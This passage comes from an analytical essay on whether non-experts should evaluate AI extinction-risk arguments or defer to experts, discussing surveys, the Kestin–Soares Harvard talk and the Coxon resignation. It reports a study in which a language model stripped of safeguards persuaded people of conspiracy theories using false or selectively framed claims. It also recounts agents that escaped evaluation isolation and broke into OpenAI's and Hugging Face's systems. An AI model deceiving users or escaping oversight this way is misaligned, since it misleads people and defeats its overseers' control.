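He also acknowledges a weakness in people's judgment. As Harkness (2020) describes his view, people evolved to judge familiar companions whose claims they could test against experience. Scientific ideas come from strangers and often seem bizarre, so the usual plausibility check fails and people have to rely on whether the argument seems sound. The case for AI doom fits this description unusually well. Nobody has encountered a machine smarter than all of humanity, so the story may feel far-fetched, or true to someone brought up on science fiction, but neither feeling is much evidence of whether it is true.

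The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that the average person is less gullible than people suppose, but doesn't believe this makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Recent experiments tested this with a persuader much more patient than a propagandist.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with a large language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the chosen theories false.

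If being convinced tracked the truth well, the model should have had much more success against the theories than for them. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. The difference was not statistically significant. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and thought they had learned more from them. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and gave much the same picture. (A pooled analysis of several ratings across all four experiments points the other way, so the belief scores are firmer evidence than the ratings.)

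The model could invent evidence, the listener was undecided, and nobody argued the other side, which are close to the worst conditions for a lay reader. In the first experiment, 26.5 per cent of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were plainly false, and listeners couldn't check them mid-conversation.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11. This was partly because the model, when limited to facts, sometimes argued against the theory it was meant to promote. So knowing that a speaker is honest helps a listener even if she can't judge the argument. A person without a diploma can be as honest as a professor, though honesty isn't usually counted as a credential.

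Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model raised belief in the theories by between 5 and 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues think it did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A sincere writer can do the same by accident. If he has believed for twenty years that AI will kill everyone, he remembers and explains best the facts that support him, and his argument can be misleading even if each fact is true. A professor who has spent those years building AI systems also remembers and explains some true facts better than others.

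In some of the results, the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. A large change of mind is therefore better evidence that an argument is sound than a small one, though not decisive. After people had heard the case for a theory, a second conversation that corrected the false claims cut their belief by 19 points, to below where it had started, which supports the old advice to hear the other side. People in the fourth experiment also seemed more careful in public than in private. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour on social media, while hearing the case for it had little effect. Mercier would probably expect that, since a foolish post can damage its author's reputation.

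### Soares at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction. He then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department and had collected counterarguments beforehand, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at the start and the end, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

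The rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 per cent overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
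| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

A rationalist can read this as people learning. Someone who hears a good argument for the first time should change her mind, while someone who has heard it many times has no new reason to. On this reading, the experts did not change their views because they had taken the argument into account years ago.

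A defender of deference can read the same table as showing who could see the gaps in the argument. The less people knew, the more the talk moved them, and only in the group that claimed the most knowledge did nobody become more worried. Kestin and Soares themselves think the experts may have been better placed to appreciate counterarguments in the conversation, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may understand human goals better.

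The answers people gave before the talk don't fit the first reading well. If the arguments were good and their effect lasted, people who had already heard a lot about them should have arrived more worried than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and worry before the talk. Less familiar people gave higher estimates only afterwards. Perhaps the effect of the arguments fades as people hear the replies. But perhaps the only newcomers who attend such a talk are those who already half believe that everyone will die, in which case the two groups' starting points can't be compared.

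The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. But Scharrer's readers also became more confident after reading text that gave them no better reason to be, so we can't use greater confidence to decide between the two interpretations.

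The group of experts is too small to tell us much. Two of the ten moved, both down, which would happen one time in four if movers were equally likely to go up or down. Even if experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, about 22 per cent, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did. They also described themselves as experts. The pattern among the other 78 is much firmer.

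The audience had chosen to come, and before the talk 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted since those surveys, but the gap is large. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, is also an author of the paper. Nobody gave a comparable audience an equally polished talk on why the danger is remote. If 60 per cent of newcomers had moved down after such a talk, it would be clear that they were responding to polish.

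The survey also doesn't show how a speaker without credentials would have done. Soares has a degree and has worked at Google, and he spoke at an event run by Harvard's Division of Science, alongside a Harvard physics teacher. A man with no high-school diploma giving the same talk in a public library might have persuaded fewer people, or the same number.

### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments varied both the speaker's credentials and the soundness of the argument on the subject of AI risk. A new experiment could do so by reusing the Missouri design but defining a strong argument as a sound one. The researchers would choose a few dozen claims about present AI systems whose truth other researchers have established but the public doesn't know, such as whether a model trained in a certain way went on to pursue a goal its engineers hadn't intended. For each claim they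 would write a sound argument and a flawed one of the same length and difficulty. Specialists who disagree about extinction risk would have to agree on where the flaw was. The researchers shouldn't select arguments by how well laypeople like them in advance, because laypeople's reaction is what the experiment would measure.

Readers would see each argument attributed to a self-taught writer, a professor of computer science or no one. Half the readers would be laypeople and half engineers. Each would state a probability before reading the argument, after reading it, after reading a rebuttal and a month later. The shares of sound and flawed arguments that convinced each group would replace the invented 0.8 and 0.6 in the worked example. If the laypeople did nearly as well as the engineers, the rationalist advice would be good for most of the public. If flawed arguments convinced the laypeople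 nearly as often as sound ones, they would do better to consider who wrote the argument.

The researchers would also need to know how much weight the professor's name deserved before they could tell whether readers gave it too much or too little. They could ask real professors and real self-taught writers to judge the same claims, then count how often each group was right.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. By the usual standards of statistical power, distinguishing a rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 takes roughly 80 readers for each version. Distinguishing 80 from 75 takes about 1,100, and a difference that small would matter, because a reader with those rates should hardly trust her own reaction. Even a clear result would apply directly only to claims about existing systems. Readers who can spot a bad argument about how a model behaves today might still be unable to spot one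 about a superintelligence, where specialists don't agree on which steps are flawed.

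## Whether there is an expert verdict on AI risk to defer to

Suppose the accountant stops judging the argument herself and defers to the experts. Huemer would have her accept their view if they agree and suspend judgement if they don't. So she has to find out whether AI experts agree and whether their expertise covers her question.

### What AI experts have signed and said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Field (2025) writes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the signatories included many of the most notable AI scientists.

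Those names show that people with degrees worry about extinction too. They are a poor guide to how worried to be, because the sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and wants more research grants could sign it alongside someone who puts the chance at 95 per cent and wants a worldwide ban.

Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for the work on neural networks that led to present AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent, Bengio's as 20 and LeCun's as below 0.01, at least a thousand times lower than either. Yudkowsky's is above 95. Some people on the list mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of human control,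 but a difference in definitions can't explain much of a thousandfold gap. Because all three researchers share the prize, a listener who ranks speakers by their prizes can't use it to choose between their estimates.

Surveys at least don't depend on who is famous. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

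The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. If nine researchers say 5 per cent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. Deferring to the median means ignoring the tenth researcher as an outlier, while the mean counts his figure in full. Whichever measure one uses, few researchers agree with Yudkowsky, since a mean of 16.2 per cent allows at most about one in six to give a figure as high as his.

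A newer survey seems to show more worry. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 conference presenters, mostly academics, in which over half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because Grace and colleagues asked the extinction question in several ways in 2023. When they asked respondents to assume that AI would come to outperform people at every task, 38 per cent gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

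A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and reached a different conclusion. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers that the survey "suggests not". Both conclusions could be right, since a researcher may think there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and still worry mostly about privacy or biased data.

The newest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual, and five of them more than 10 per cent even with pragmatic precautions. The definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above 100 billion dollars, which one very bad hurricane can cause. The study is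 therefore evidence that experts worry about serious harm soon, but it provides almost no information about whether they expect extinction. The researchers also used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer in rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think, so some of the agreement comes from the procedure.

### Why the experts disagree

Field wanted to explain the spread. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

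| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
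| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Since 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent think the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must think both. Anyone who cites the 77 per cent as a consensus is therefore including people who think the risks are overstated. The groups differ least on whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves, the claim that sounds most like science fiction, and most on whether the danger is overstated. They seem to disagree less about how a powerful AI would behave than about whether people could cope with it.

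Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents in the first cluster knew less of the AI safety literature. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that a capable system will seek things like survival whatever its final goal, because they help with almost any goal. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the idea, but that figure covers only those who said they knew it well or fairly well. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

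Field's data only weakly support the idea that respondents were unworried because they didn't know the arguments. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who were already worried may simply have read more about the subject. Field also gave the respondents a short passage to read, in some cases a vivid warning about the near future, and their opinions hardly moved. If ignorance of the arguments were the obstacle, the passage should have had a larger effect, though it took only five minutes to read. The worried respondents also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

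The sample is small, and respondents chose to reply. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of it, at most ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Their averages therefore reflect one circle in Cambridge and may not represent the whole field.

If the accountant follows Huemer strictly, she can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and that researchers should work on preventing one, but she should suspend judgement about how likely it is.

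### Experts in what

She might also be asking the wrong people. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists covering the AI scare of September 2026 assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender says reporters readily believe anyone from the industry, whether they predict paradise or doom, and pigeonhole outside critics as sceptics.

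Ball argues that AI builders aren't authorities on minds, partly because of their record. Early AI researchers treated chess as a hallmark of human-like intelligence, and some expected machines that think like people within a couple of decades. No computer beat the world champion until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, and nobody thought it knew it had won. Hinton now suspects that current systems have some kind of awareness, but Ball says very few cognitive scientists agree.

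This is a fair reason to ignore Hinton on consciousness. It weakens the case for extinction risk less, because that case requires only a machine that behaves as if it wants something, as Deep Blue did, not a conscious one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued to Alexander that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that since 2019 Pinker had repeatedly thought it implausible that AI would get much smarter than it already was. If that is a fair summary, expertise on the human mind was a poor guide to what larger language models would do. Pinker later distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

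Ball's and Bender's objection has more force on questions about society, such as who would win a conflict with a superintelligence, because these fall outside a machine learning researcher's expertise. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the political journalist Josh Marshall agrees with Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Marshall also thinks their percentages are late-night dormitory talk, since they have no way to work out such numbers. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* likewise calls the figures guesswork that looks mathematical. Rationalists state probabilities so that others can correct them, but these outsiders see the practice as bluffing.

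Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and policy at University College London, warns in Ball's article that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect the power the companies already have. Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's AI ethics team, made a similar complaint about Hinton in 2023. She said in TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* that he was skipping over harms that were already hurting people to worry about something more distant. These are arguments about what deserves attention first, and both could be correct even if the distant danger is real.

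Most critics, including a linguist and a science writer, are also writing outside their fields. Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, is better placed to judge whether anyone can build a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to make such a machine, or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Many of Field's respondents would have agreed with him, since only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce AGI, though the survey predates the models of 2026. The AI lecturer Jerry Kaplan goes further in his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, where he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and ranks it with an alien invasion.

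In principle, the accountant could defer to different experts on each step of the argument. She could ask machine learning researchers whether a superintelligence is possible, and other specialists whether it would turn on people and whether it would win. If they gave each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the previous steps had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent. Nobody has assembled such a panel. She would also have to trust whoever chose the steps, because Yudkowsky would say that disaster has many routes and these steps describe only one.

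### Five voices or one

Goldman's warning about gurus and their followers applies to the worried AI experts too. Suppose the accountant thinks a claim is 10 per cent likely, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an expert is three times likelier to assent to it if it is true. Each independent assent multiplies the odds by three. After five of them,

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27, or odds of 27 to 1, which is about 96 per cent.

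If all five took the view from a single source and would have repeated it whether it was true or false, only the source's own assent counts:

(1/9) × 3 = 1/3, or odds of 1 to 3, which is 25 per cent.

Two separate sources would bring her to 50 per cent, three to 75 and four to 90. In an intermediate case, one person originated the view and the other four would have been somewhat quicker to drop it if it were false, so that each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. She then ends at about 63 per cent.

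For a reader deciding whether to defer to experts, Newport's and Marshall's arguments are most useful when read as being about whether the experts formed their views independently. In a New York Times column of 5 September 2026, carried in translation by the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), Newport asks why the heads of AI companies talk so darkly about their own products, and answers that many of them came from Yudkowsky's circle. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI in 2023, was active enough in the community that Yudkowsky named a character in his Harry Potter serial after him. Newport also traces Dario and Daniela Amodei's founding of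 Anthropic partly to worries about alignment, which rationalists had taken up early.

Some of these ties are stronger evidence of influence than others. An introduction to an investor shows who knew whom, but not that Hassabis or Legg got any belief from Yudkowsky. Attending a weekly reading group is much closer to taking a view from a source. Newport adds that Altman and Amodei seem to have moved away from Yudkowsky's more extreme ideas. That somewhat weakens Newport's case, because people who have rejected part of what they learned have presumably examined it.

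Newport concludes, more narrowly, that when these executives use frightening language, they needn't have seen frightening new evidence, since rationalists have always talked this way. The arithmetic supports him. But he also calls the talk an exaggeration that should make people angry, and a shared background can't establish that. When the accountant learns that five voices are really one, her estimate falls from 96 per cent back to 25, which is still more than the 10 she started with. Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that rationalism and its neighbouring movements are a mix of absurd ideas, and that the number of doomers who belong to them gives him pause, but that nobody can infer from this that AI is fine. In another post there, he noted that the same circles include people building AI and people sounding the alarm, so nobody can infer from the shared background which of the two to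 do.

In *Will AI Kill You?*, a reply to Newport, the journalist Jesse Singal calls this sort of reasoning the Weirdo Argument. He grants that the rationalist world contains a lot of polyamory and other things that put off newcomers, and discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. He thinks none of this bears on whether the rationalists are right. He is also baffled by Newport's examples of a calmer attitude, China and Jensen Huang, who as head of the chip maker Nvidia has more reason than almost anyone to want the public relaxed about AI.

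Singal is right about odd company and about Huang, but he is answering the complaint that these people are strange. The better complaint is that their views are not independent, so their agreement should count for less, as it would if five respectable bankers had all heard a rumour from the same colleague.

Some worried experts do seem to have reached their concern independently. At 75, Hinton left Google and said he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had studied all his life could reason. Bengio told the Associated Press that week that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT had prompted his concern. A collection of quotations at AI Impacts includes an earlier remark by Bengio that he wasn't concerned about warnings from people like Elon Musk. Both men therefore resisted or ignored the idea for years, and changed their minds when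 the systems improved. Bengio may have changed his mind partly because Hinton did, so they might not count as two fully independent sources.

Field's survey offers further evidence, though he didn't collect it for this purpose. Most of his respondents barely knew the movement's vocabulary, and 77 per cent had at most heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea about which goals to give an AI. Half of them nevertheless expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. They can hardly have got this from the Sequences, though they could have got it from films. Newport could reply that the respondents who knew the literature best were the most worried, as one would expect if worry spreads through reading it.

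Alexander's article has a third kind of evidence. Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before he had a company to promote, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him 2 million dollars. These facts are strong evidence that the worry is sincere. They don't show where it came from, though they are often taken as proof of independence, and an early date fits Newport's account as well as Alexander's. In their answer to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares "beg" people to evaluate the claims and stop arguing over the schemes of executives, but this doesn't help someone who is deferring because she can't evaluate the claims.

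If she counts Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei as a single source, as Newport might, and adds Hinton and Bengio as two more, she reaches 75 per cent, or 50 if Bengio was following Hinton. LeCun's dissent, if it is as informative as their assent, divides the odds by three and lowers those figures to 50 and 25. The starting figure and the multiplier are invented, so none of these percentages is an estimate of the danger. But in this example, who learned from whom makes as much difference as the opinion of a Turing Award winner.

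Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind counts for more than another endorsement of the book, because they were reacting to what AI systems did. An endorsement can at best convince a reader that the book's argument is sound.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, three days after Newport's column, a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* lists laboratory staff who publicly agreed within 72 hours, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put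 the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. By the next night Coxon had appeared on CNN, and Hinton had told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic, since others had been saying the same for years, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book had come out the year before. The episode looks like a test of how much the messenger matters. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, and Soares made the case at length and reached the best-seller list, but the junior researcher, who worked at a leading laboratory, reached far more people with a few posts.

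It is a poor test, though, because the two messages weren't the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Coxon also reported what his colleagues privately believe, and an employee is a far better witness to that than any outsider, with or without a degree. Listeners who accepted his report of those beliefs may then have gone on to accept the beliefs themselves.

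In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another during an evaluation, found ways to communicate and broke into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. By Singal's account, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. He considers the attack a low-stakes version of what doomers have long described, in which a system does harm without malice because the harm helps with its task. Newport and Kaplan reject that interpretation. But readers in September 2026 had a news story about AI systems escaping control, whereas a year earlier they had only an argument that this might happen.

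Reports of other hacks followed through the summer, and Newport was already describing a sour public mood before Coxon wrote anything. Within days of the resignation, the colleagues who backed him had added many more witnesses. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had also changed some minds earlier. According to the blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger before either the attack or the resignation.

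Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely, had far better credentials than Coxon. If standing decided how much notice the public takes, his departure should have been the tipping point, but Singal says Coxon's was. Timing probably explains more of the difference than the messenger does. The comparison with Yudkowsky is still consistent with Ball's view that people trust whoever makes the technology, but a single episode with so many changes isn't enough to separate that explanation from timing.

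Coxon's job seemed to make him an independent voice from inside the industry. Marshall then pointed to a newspaper profile that said Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture. If so, his belief in the danger may come from the same source as the book, and his resignation adds less to the case than it seemed to. His report of what goes on inside the laboratories is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the Sequences.

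People also argued over what he had sacrificed. Alexander thought he had probably given up millions of dollars in equity. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, he had pledged by November to donate his equity, which suggests he had kept at least some of it until then. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast invitations, book deals and job offers from campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning.

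### What the public objects to

If credentials were the main obstacle, we would expect people who reject warnings about AI to say so. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports their reasons. In an earlier poll, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The researchers put the statement to a new sample, of whom 31 per cent disagreed, and asked them why.

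| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

No theme on the list is about who was speaking. The closest thing is a handful of remarks such as "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". This is mildly good news for self-taught writers, but the respondents were judging a sentence rather than a person, so they had little reason to mention anyone's degree. People may also distrust a speaker without giving that as their reason.

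The answers fit the guess that timing mattered in 2026. More than a fifth of those who disagreed had thought that AI wasn't a threat yet, and others were sure that people would remain in control. News that hundreds of agents had broken out of a test is better evidence against both views than any professor's signature.

Polling by David Shor, which Zvi quotes, found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in the week after Coxon's post as in the year before it. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Sixty-four per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Three years earlier, 59 per cent had endorsed the differently worded 2023 statement, so Coxon may have changed how much people think about the danger more than how many believe in it.

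Zvi also reports that voters are even less happy for the heads of AI companies to hold power than for politicians to. Perhaps that dislike helps someone who has just quit one of those companies. But that question was about power, and none of these polls asked voters whose claims about AI they believe.

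## Why these writers can seem arrogant

The accountant could accept that a man without a degree may be right about AI and still leave the library thinking he was full of himself. She might then lose interest before weighing his argument or looking up his record. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a conversation in 2010 in which a character tells the younger Yudkowsky that when he says certain things out loud, "people start saying the word 'arrogance' a lot", and that he doesn't fully understand why. The dialogue then offers an explanation, which is easier to judge after looking at what he and Soares do that could seem arrogant.

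### Five habits

Warning of a neglected danger means saying that other people neglected it, which is bound to annoy them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book, comparing researchers who hope to make AI safe to alchemists proclaiming grand principles for turning lead into gold. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier writes that the book's subtext is that all these people are idiots. She thinks the researchers respect the problem as much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but expect AI to improve gradually, which would leave many chances to correct mistakes. She adds that the comparison is unfair to alchemists, whose texts are painfully specific about procedure.

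The authors also state their conclusion with near-certainty. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Few AI researchers put the risk nearly that high, so if he is right, most of them are badly wrong about their own subject. Kraus calls such confidence premature and asks for "a healthy dose of humility and unease on both sides".

Yudkowsky sometimes treats a question about his qualifications as a mistake in reasoning. In the dialogue, a critic called Pat Modesto asks what he has written that makes him think he could produce the most-reviewed Harry Potter story on the internet. The younger Yudkowsky replies that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license", meaning proof that he already has the social standing for such a plan. Pat answers: "Ad hominem; you haven't answered my question." Pat has a point, because a person's earlier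 stories are good evidence about his next one. Yudkowsky had also complained to Horgan about people who psychoanalyse a speaker instead of looking at the claim. His character does the same thing to Pat, which Yudkowsky presumably noticed, since he wrote both parts.

A newcomer also runs into a private vocabulary. The characters in the dialogue mention "planning on the mainline", "Murphyjitsu" and passing someone's "ITT". Collier has to explain "FOOM", the community's word for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon exceeds all of humanity. The accountant uses jargon too, but her clients assume that a professional body has checked what she means by it. A stranger's private terms may instead suggest a group whose members have settled everything among themselves. The problem extends beyond the rationalists. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* opens by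 comparing the whole world of artificial intelligence, as it looks from outside, to an arcane religion. The book is plainer than the old essays and avoids the common term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree about what it means.

The length of their answers can also make these writers seem arrogant. Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the New Statesman, puts Yudkowsky's Harry Potter serial at 661,619 words and cites a later work of 1.8 million. He jokes that Soares's contribution to the new book was to curtail his co-author's logorrhea. *Hero Licensing* takes more than ten thousand words to address whether its author is qualified to write fan fiction. There is a good reason for this, since a case with many steps needs space, and listeners may hold a missing step against the speaker. But someone who asks a short question and gets an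 essay may feel that the writer has given her homework. Brevity has drawbacks too. Collier finds the new book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but significantly less coherent, and she refers curious readers to the long blog posts.

### Yudkowsky's own explanation

Pat's doubts about the Harry Potter story come with a calculation. The main fan fiction site has about 500,000 Harry Potter stories. Pat sets aside 90 per cent as bad and 90 per cent of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000. He generously puts Yudkowsky in the top tenth of those, with a 1 in 500 chance of being the best, and halves that to 1 in 1,000 to allow for stories on other sites. The younger Yudkowsky says 10 per cent. He hasn't multiplied anything. He asked himself which bets he would take, and found that he would happily bet on success at 20 to 1 but would be nervous about betting against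 it at 4 to 1. He then picked a figure between them:

√(20 × 4) ≈ 9, or odds of 9 to 1 against

Pat becomes more indignant after learning that this author hasn't consulted any leading writer of Harry Potter fiction, can't name any of its awards, and hasn't read books four to six of the original series.

A second critic, Maude Stevens, then joins them. Pat thinks Yudkowsky might well contribute usefully to AI alignment, because almost nobody is working on it. Maude finds this ridiculous. To her, fan fiction is trivial, and saving the world is a job for professors at leading universities. Both critics see the same lack of qualifications, but Pat objects to his ambitions in fan fiction and Maude to his ambitions in AI alignment. Pat knows the pecking order among fan fiction writers and feels that Yudkowsky has disrespected it, and Maude feels the same about the pecking order in science.

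Yudkowsky calls this instinct status regulation. In his account, people feel that someone needs a certain standing before even trying for a higher one. Trying implies that the person thinks they have a chance, and people find this offensive in someone of low standing. When he was younger, Yudkowsky assumed that people objected only to those who claimed honours they hadn't earned, and that nobody could mind a person trying to be useful.

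Maude reaches her conclusion first and finds reasons for it afterwards. She begins by saying that many researchers are already working on the problem. When that argument fails, she says that the people who award grants must have looked into it and found it unimportant. When the younger Yudkowsky replies that researchers have reached no such consensus, she suggests that the grant-makers are waiting for the right moment. The three explanations contradict one another, but in each of them the respected people have overlooked nothing.

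In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the book that the dialogue supplements, Yudkowsky gives another reason for suspicion. Underconfidence is as much an error as overconfidence, yet he sees people who attempt a lot heatedly accused of overconfidence, and hardly ever sees anyone accused of underconfidence. He says he doesn't feel the instinct to regulate status himself and inferred it from other people's behaviour. Bayesian Investor's 2017 review, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, finds status regulation plausible but hard to detect. The reviewer more easily recognises the book's other explanation for excessive modesty, an exaggerated fear of trying something and failing.

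The theory is appealing, but Yudkowsky invented both of the critics who illustrate it. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when his serial was already the most-reviewed Harry Potter story on the site, so readers know from the start who will be right, as they do with the story of the Wright brothers. Amateurs who were equally confident but failed don't write such dialogues. Yudkowsky replies that he had practised betting on uncertain things and checking the results, which most of those amateurs presumably hadn't.

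People can also use a theory of this kind to dismiss any objection. Once a reader has decided that Maude's first three reasons are excuses, he will probably treat her fourth as an excuse too, even though it might be correct. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wrote that he didn't want to taint all humility with the suspicion of bad motives. He holds that one should show why an idea is wrong before speculating about the emotions behind it. People who pick up the phrase "hero license" without the rest of the book can easily skip that step.

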